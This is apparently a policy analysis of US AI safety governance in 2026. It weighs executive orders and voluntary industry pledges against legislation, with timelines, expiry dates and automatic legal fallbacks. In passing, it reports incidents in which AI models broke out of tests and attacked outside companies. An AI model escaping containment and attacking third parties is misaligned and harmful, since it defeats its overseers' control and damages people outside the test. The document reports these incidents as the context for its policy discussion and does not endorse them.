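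Congress can act quickly after a disaster, but the results are uneven. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Fourteen years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records went beyond what the act allowed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law five weeks after WorldCom revealed its accounting fraud, and most of it is still in force. One difference is that, after months of hearings on Enron, a Senate committee had approved a version of Sarbanes-Oxley a week before WorldCom's announcement. If an AI disaster forces Congress to act within weeks, it will do better with a bill that committees have already debated.

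#### Who wants a law soon

Several legislators want to make the current arrangements permanent. Senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call he was glad the administration was already testing models informally, but wanted to "firm it up" so that testing would continue. The five Democratic senators who asked the White House for its testing criteria also said that companies need clear rules instead of ad hoc orders that keep changing.

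In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to the leaders of the administration's AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* presents AI safety and the growing cyber threat as parts of one problem. The senators saw no need to choose between urgent defense and lasting standards. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they asked for more rigorous testing, new safety standards and greater use of AI in defense.

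Part of the industry agrees. After the November elections, the tech policy coalition Chamber of Progress called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards. It hopes consumer protection will get more attention once Democrats take the majority in January, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026).

Policy researchers have mostly criticized Order 14409 for what it leaves out. A writer for Just Security called it a "sturdy foundation" for reviewing models, but said the administration's refusal to make review compulsory weakened it. Matthew Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it a good start but said more robust policy needs to follow. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI asked Congress to turn the order into law and require the reviews, California Insider reports. None of them objected to the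 government acting quickly on cyber threats.

### How fast each route was, and what it delivered

Executive action has been much faster than legislation.

| Measure | Period | Time taken | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 to finished framework | June 2 to August 1, 2026 | 60 days | Unpublished, voluntary procedures for reviewing closed models |
| Accord to first deadlines | September 29 to December 31, 2026 | 93 days | Due by then: a safety team, an outside auditor and a roadmap at each company |
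| California's SB 53, introduction to force | January 7, 2025 to January 1, 2026 | 359 days | Enforceable duties to follow a published safety framework and report incidents |
| EU AI Act, proposal to enforcement against frontier developers | April 21, 2021 to August 2, 2026 | 1,929 days (over five years) | Duties to reduce risks, with powers to demand documents, restrict models and impose fines |

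These times depend heavily on which start and end dates are used. The 60-day count for Order 14409 is based on the White House's statement that it finished the framework by the deadline. 高 reports that on August 4 the participants were still discussing whether to meet again to settle details, and that it was unclear whether the text was final.

The count for the order also leaves out the time officials took to respond. Raul Brens Jr. of the Atlantic Council says the government's coordinated response came about two months after the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos. He asks whether a 30-day window before release would give slower institutions enough time to prepare if the fastest response took that long.

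The 359-day figure for SB 53 understates how long California took, because it leaves out the stricter bill that the governor vetoed. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, California took almost 23 months. The five-year figure for the AI Act overstates the time, because the original proposal did not cover general-purpose models. The European Parliament adopted its position on them in June 2023, a little over three years before enforcement began.

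Even the shortest of these legislative timelines is too long for a threat that is already here. Open models are only months behind closed ones in cyber capability. If a legislature started work on the day a dangerous closed model appeared, it would still be debating when attackers could download an open model with similar capability. Only powers and agreements that already exist can help with that model.

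But a law also covers every later model. If Congress had moved as fast after the first White House commitments of July 2023 as California did with SB 53, a federal law would have been in force by July 2024, almost two years before Order 14409. Congress is usually slower, and a law written in 2023 might not have covered the incidents of 2026, in which models attacked outsiders during testing. Still, more than three years have passed since those commitments, and each delay rested on the assumption that there was no time to legislate.

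The order probably came quickly partly because it placed so few demands on companies. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested approving models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The tech industry and others in the White House pushed back, and the final order did not include the idea.

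The order's defensive measures have limits too. Sara Ann Brackett of the Atlantic Council notes that the government's existing database of software flaws already had a historically large backlog, and that the order created another body without giving the struggling agencies more resources. Her colleague Safa Shahwan Edwards adds that a small utility may get access to a powerful model but lack the staff to use it. Only Congress can provide much more money for either problem.

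The fastest action, the June export controls on Anthropic's models, relied on a statute Congress passed in 2018. The EU's AI Office also moved quickly, sending its first formal questions to developers 22 days after its powers took effect. Officials can act quickly when a legislature has done the slow work of passing a law years earlier, so anyone who prefers fast executive action also has a reason to support passing laws in advance.

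### Do the two compete?

Officials have limited time, and negotiating a bill would add to the work of the few people who already handle much of it. In August the White House still had no single office in charge of dealing with AI companies. Cairncross, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary reportedly shared the lead. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council warned that the order created a second track for testing cyber capabilities alongside CAISI's, which could confuse companies about which agency to work with.

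However, members of Congress and their staff do most of the work of legislating, and they do not test models. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act 51 days after Trump signed Order 14409, while officials were still designing the framework, and neither project stopped the other.

Emergencies can also help a bill advance. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) describes proposals from both parties that followed the summer's cyber incidents. According to his sources, an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motive for the Senate negotiations between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar. Attention to near-term danger gave the senators a reason to work on a law, but they did not agree enough to finish one.

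Pursuing longer-term law could make near-term threats harder to address, because voluntary testing depends on industry goodwill that a strict bill could exhaust. The risk of losing Anthropic's goodwill is small, since it has asked for mandatory testing. The risk is larger with Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which belong to a coalition that opposes early restrictions on open models. Meta and Nvidia also signed the accord, and might cooperate less if Congress moved toward such restrictions.

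Testing can in turn improve a law. A legislator who wants to require a test needs to know that it works, how long it takes and what score should cause concern. The results from the British institute's Zero Energy range showed Parliament and Congress concretely what current models can do. The SI Force could add to this, since Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and critical infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

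Legislators can learn from this work only if they see it, and much of the American work is secret. Steven Tiell of the Atlantic Council objects that Congress and local governments will have to act on assessments they cannot check. Officials could brief the relevant committees in closed sessions, as they do on intelligence matters, and publish whatever would not help an attacker.

*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* mentions a precedent for moving from executive policy to law. Quantum computers may one day break the encryption that protects government data. The Department of Homeland Security published a roadmap for replacing that encryption in 2021, President Biden gave agencies instructions in a memorandum in May 2022, and Congress passed a law on the subject that December. But that law required federal agencies to prepare their own computers.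 It placed no duties on an industry that could lobby against it, so it was much easier to pass than an AI safety law would be.

### A different argument from the one in 2023

The dispute over which should come first resembles an older one about present and future harms. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Critics including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender replied that the letter drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. The argument grew sharper that May, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

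The debate in 2026 is about whether to use voluntary commitments or law first, often against the same harm, whereas in 2023 people argued about which harms deserved attention. Someone who cares only about cyberattacks can want a law immediately because voluntary reviews may lapse, and someone who fears extinction can support the accord because no law is ready. Amodei has supported both approaches, signing the accord while calling for a federal agency.

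The meaning of "near-term" has also changed. In 2023 it usually referred to problems like discrimination and the treatment of workers, which the accord's four layers do not address. Now it mostly refers to cyberattacks and other security threats. Some dangers that critics once considered speculative have since happened on a small scale, such as models breaking out of a test and attacking another company.

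### Pledges, a law or both

Governments have four broad options, and each depends on different assumptions.

| Option | When it works best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges only | A few willing companies build all the dangerous models, and the risks change too fast for legislators | A company leaves when its promise becomes expensive |
| Law only | Congress can agree on a good law soon, and no serious threat arrives first | Nothing protects the public in the meantime |
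| Both at once | Companies keep cooperating while Congress works on a bill | The law copies weak voluntary standards |
| Pledges with an expiry date or legal fallback | Outsiders can easily check whether companies have kept their promises | Legislators postpone the fallback when the date comes |

Pledges alone look less convincing as open models catch up, because the developers of those models may never join. Relying only on a law makes little sense in the United States in 2026, since even on an optimistic timetable most duties would not begin for a year or more. Pursuing both is the natural choice for anyone who accepts that attacks are urgent and that laws are slow. This approach assumes that companies will keep cooperating as a bill advances, which is plausible because several leading executives publicly support regulation.

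OpenAI wants the states to go first instead. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wants California, New York, Illinois and other states to pass similar laws until they amount to a common standard, which Congress would then adopt nationally. That would give Congress an existing standard to work from, but only if the states keep their rules alike. Anthropic also objects to a federal law that replaces state laws with anything weaker.

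#### Expiry dates

An expiry date affects pledges and laws in opposite ways. If the accord ended on December 31, 2027, officials and companies would have to meet again and decide what to change. But a company that no longer wanted to take part could let the accord lapse without the embarrassment of withdrawing. An expiry date on a pledge therefore helps only if something better is ready to replace the pledge.

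Giving a law an expiry date addresses Cairncross's worry about rules that are hard to reverse. Congress set expiry dates for several surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act and renewed them repeatedly. When the power behind the phone records program was due to expire in 2015, supporters needed a new vote to keep it, and Congress replaced bulk collection with a narrower system. Without the expiry date, opponents would have needed the votes to repeal it. But companies may put off expensive changes if they expect a law to expire, as the audit duties in the June House draft would have.

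#### Automatic legal fallbacks

An automatic fallback is a legal duty that takes effect if a voluntary arrangement misses a stated goal. Under Germany's 1991 packaging rules, for example, companies avoided a compulsory deposit on throwaway drinks bottles and cans as long as refillable containers kept at least 72 percent of the market. The share fell below that level in 1997, but further surveys and lawsuits followed, and the deposit did not start until January 2003. The fallback eventually worked, but even a simple numerical test led to years of delay.

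A similar law for AI could require yearly audits, with published conclusions, for any frontier developer that had not voluntarily published an audit by a set date. Little would change for companies that kept their promise, but the others would face fines the next day without a new vote in Congress.

The trigger has to be something an outsider can check, such as "The auditor published a conclusion by June 30." A vague condition like "The company took safety seriously" would lead to litigation over whether it had been met. Legislators would also have to define the audit well enough that a company could not satisfy the condition with a short letter from a sympathetic consultant.

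Congress can also write laws with fallback rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline. In 1984 it set dates after which companies could no longer put certain untreated hazardous wastes in landfills, unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards by then. This gave industry a reason to want the agency to finish on time. An AI law could likewise bring basic safety standards into force if the responsible agency missed its deadline for writing better ones.

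Congress would still have to agree on a fallback's duties, the responsible agency and the effect on state laws before the voluntary period began. The fallback might be easier to pass than an ordinary law, because companies that kept their promises would have less to fear from it, and a senator who trusts the accord could vote for it without expecting it to take effect. The president could create a weaker version without Congress by announcing that, after a certain date, agencies would stop buying models from companies without a published audit, though a successor could cancel that.
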